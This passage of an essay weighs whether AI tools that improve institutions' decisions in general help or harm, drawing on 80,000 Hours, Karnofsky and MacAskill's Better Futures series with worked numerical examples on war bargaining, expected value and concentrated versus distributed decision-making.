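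Moss also noted that improving institutions' decisions in general could help the less scrupulous ones win power and influence, because they have more options. If better tools make rivals equally good at finding profitable plans, a company willing to carry out all of them has an advantage over one that rejects the cruel or dishonest ones. Reformers could try to offset this by helping only the more ethical competitor, such as the kindest of three companies that make meat substitutes. Moss thought the effects of such help could be large but very hard to predict, especially when the competitors are countries.

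### Harms that nobody wants

The case for general improvement is much stronger when it would help prevent disasters that are bad under almost any goal. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide for people choosing a career, mentions wars that all parties later regretted. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war because they can't share information or make reliable commitments, even though a settlement would leave everyone better off.

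Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each 20. If both know their chances are even, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both would accept any division that gave each more than 30. But if each believes it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each expects 55 from fighting. No division of 100 gives both that much, so they fight. A forecast that both sides trusted would make a settlement possible, whether the countries were kind or ruthless.

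A forecast that only one side sees can have the opposite effect. Suppose one country learns from it that it has a 95 percent chance of winning, while the other still thinks the chances are even. The stronger country now wants at least 75 and the weaker one at least 30, so again no division satisfies both. If the weaker country could see and trust the forecast, it would expect to lose 15 by fighting and would probably accept 25 or less. The terms of that peace would be very unequal, but both countries would still be better off than if they fought.

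Peace between two countries may also do nothing for anyone else. If two upstream countries avoid a war by dividing the whole river between them, farmers downstream get no water. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this kind of problem, citing Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's argument that more coordination is not always better because some groups may collude against others.

Even so, 80,000 Hours expects better decision tools to prevent more harm than they cause. It thinks few people are truly malicious, and that most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, fail to foresee the consequences or miss a less costly solution. One of its examples is companies that pollute rivers, but a company may do this knowingly because the harm falls on other people. Such a company is indifferent rather than malicious, like the upstream legislature. Indifference is much more common than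 malice, so judging these tools requires knowing how often institutions are indifferent to the people they harm.

Value-neutral reforms may still be good for the long-term future if they prevent enough wars. Marie Buhl and Tom Barnes rated features of democracy by their value for the long-term future. They gave 8 out of 10 to choosing representatives who accurately reflect voters' preferences, largely because this seemed to reduce the risks of authoritarianism and great-power conflict.

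### Rowing and steering

In Cold Takes' *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, Holden Karnofsky compares the world to a ship. *Rowing* moves the ship faster toward its current destination, by advancing science, technology and economic growth so that people can do more of whatever they want. *Steering* means looking ahead and choosing a better destination. Value-neutral improvement is mostly rowing, though better forecasts also help with steering.

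Karnofsky thinks rowing has a good record, since nearly everyone appears to be better off because of it than people were two centuries ago, though he would not have predicted this. The record of steering is less impressive. Communism aimed at a long-term utopia and failed, and he knows of hardly any cases in which people foresaw a particular development more than 10 or 20 years ahead and acted on it successfully. He still favours more steering now, because climate change and advanced AI are easier to see coming than most past developments were. He is also wary of rowing much faster, because a sudden acceleration might not turn out as well as the past two centuries have.

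This record is better evidence than a count of good and bad institutions, because it includes the effects of the most harmful ones. But it covers a period when states and firms depended on workers and taxpayers. If AI weakens that dependence, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, improving institutions' decisions in general may help people less than it used to. The record also looks worse if we count farmed animals, whose numbers have grown enormously as people have become richer.

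*Differential progress* means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. It is a form of steering that doesn't require people to agree on a final goal. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI systems that verify compliance with agreements could help secure safety commitments before anyone builds the most dangerous AI. Getting these systems even a few months earlier might matter. Technologies could often arrive sooner than they do. For example, the technology behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 had been proven in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020.

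Reformers who take this approach choose which tools to support, rather than which users. A system that checks whether countries are keeping a water treaty is more likely to help the farmers than one that designs dams, whoever uses it first. 80,000 Hours considers AI fact-checkers safer to build than tools for persuasion or strategic planning. Knowledge is generally safer to spread than money or weapons. A well-meaning institution with a bad plan may use new knowledge to correct the plan, while extra money would only help carry it out. But if the institution's goals are also bad, both knowledge and money can make things worse.

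### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes two ways to improve the long-term future. *Surviving* means avoiding catastrophes such as human extinction. *Flourishing* means making the future better if people do survive. MacAskill says his views are close to an 80 percent chance that humanity survives this century and a future 10 percent as good as the best feasible one if it does. If those numbers are right, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent of the value of the best feasible one.

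Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. Raising the future's quality from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

With the same numbers, general improvement could do harm even if it prevented disasters. Better decisions everywhere could halve the risk by raising the chance of survival from 80 to 90 percent. But if they also lowered the quality of the future by more than one ninth, from 10 percent to below about 8.9 percent, the expected value would fall.

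Competence could cause such a decline by helping to lock in bad goals. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, says that advanced AI could enforce commitments indefinitely, and proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat's members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. A law that gave the upstream country most of the river could also expire, though a more competent legislature would be better at getting it renewed.

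*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* adds another way goals could become fixed. If a single group permanently decided how to align the AI agents that help people make decisions, it could largely determine the future. If people could align their own agents, the effects might be just as large but much harder to predict. An institution that gives every government the same AI adviser should therefore worry about the adviser's values as well as the governments'.

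Preventing disasters can also keep people's goals from getting worse. Forethought argues that a catastrophe that killed billions without causing extinction could destroy existing democracies and leave a culture that was less cooperative, trusting and open-minded. If so, an institution that prevents a nuclear war protects people's values as well as their lives, and this might outweigh some harm from amplifying bad goals elsewhere.

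MacAskill's main doubt is whether anyone can reliably make the future flourish, so he gives such work only roughly the same priority as work on survival, despite the much larger numbers. The series has persuaded some readers, including Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who now works for Forethought (*The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, 2026).

Others raised objections with Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of 2026. One reader thought society would probably miss a target as narrow as a near-best future, and would do better to "improve the ship" so that it moves reliably toward better regions. MacAskill's aim is similar. He wants to reach *viatopia*, his term for a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions through careful reflection. Reaching it would require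 better decision-making, but also a willingness to reconsider goals, which value-neutral improvement doesn't provide.

Another reader asked why the series assumes that the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill had left out futures worse than nothing to keep the argument focused, and did not consider them very unlikely. Such futures matter a lot here because if the expected quality of the future were −5 percent instead of 10 percent, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 90 percent would lower the future's expected value from −4 to −4.5 percent.

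Participants in the thread also discussed whether to improve goals or competence first. One wanted to pause AI development immediately, partly to give people time to make AI better at moral reasoning before it advanced further. In reply, another tentatively preferred an international pause starting in two years, when AI might help so much with this work that a pause would be ten times as useful. Similarly, the upstream legislature's perfect adviser might help its members think more clearly about the farmers, but this would do the farmers little good if the legislature had already used the adviser to build the dams.

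### Whom current projects help

The field of AI tools for better decisions is still small. In 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a handful of projects building the kinds of tools it considers most promising, such as tools for forecasting, checking facts, negotiating and verifying agreements. It thought perhaps a few hundred more people should work on them, and directed newcomers to Forethought's design sketches and to project ideas from a Future of Life Foundation fellowship.

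It recommends choosing tools by their likely effects, favouring those that the market would not provide anyway, that don't advance dangerous AI capabilities, and that are more useful for good purposes than for bad ones. The most powerful groups will have the best technology by default, so it recommends wide access, rather than selecting users by their goals, to stop any one of them from gaining a dangerous advantage. Forethought also wants such tools used as widely as possible, and worries that governments will adopt them too slowly because of privacy concerns, procurement rules or unfamiliarity.

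Organisations with the older aim of improving institutions take both approaches. Moss and colleagues' list includes the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which represents particular interests, and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which works on forecasting and estimation methods that anyone can use.

Wide access looks much like the equal gain that totalled −11, except that it could also make the harmful institution less harmful, because the people it harms would have better tools too. If this changed its score from −20 to −8, the total would be +1. Whether that happens depends on what those people can do with the tools. For example, farmers could use a good forecast to stop a dam if they had a lawyer and a treaty court, but without these they would only learn sooner that their river was about to dry up.

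Access may not stay equal, either. 80,000 Hours expects companies to build forecasting tools for financial trading without any encouragement, but sees much less commercial pressure to build tools for reasoning about ethics. If access depends on the market, the largest gains will tend to go to those with money rather than those with good goals.

Forethought does consider choosing whom to help, under the heading of empowering responsible actors. Its most surprising argument is that one decision-maker may be better than many. Suppose the future will be good only if people get five separate issues right. If different groups decide them independently, each with a 50 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five go well is about 3 percent. A single decision-maker who has a 40 percent chance of getting all five right, and otherwise gets all five wrong, does far better. But if each issue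 contributed a fifth of the total value, the separate groups would achieve 50 percent of the possible value on average and the single decision-maker 40 percent. The argument also assumes that someone who is right about one issue will be right about the others, and the single decision-maker would still have a 60 percent chance of getting everything wrong, with nobody else able to correct the mistakes.

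Forethought also lists reasons for caution. People are bad at judging who is responsible, particularly when they conclude that they themselves are. People also tend to resist attempts to give someone else's values more influence, and to cooperate with those who help them get what they want. Forethought therefore generally prefers systems that distribute power and ways of gaining influence, such as public argument, that work better for people who are right. This counts against appointing one trusted decision-maker, but a reformer doesn't have to help everyone equally and could still refuse to work for the dam builders.

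An adviser could also improve decisions and goals together. Forethought would like AI systems to push back when users have narrow aims, as a good human adviser would, and compares this to surrounding a president with people of moral character rather than yes-men. Reformers could offer such an adviser to every institution with less risk, because it would tell the legislature about the farmers' losses as well as plan the dams. But Forethought doubts that companies will make AI systems that question moral assumptions very deeply, since companies want their models to be predictable and uncontroversial. The legislature could also buy a different adviser that mentions the farmers only when asked.
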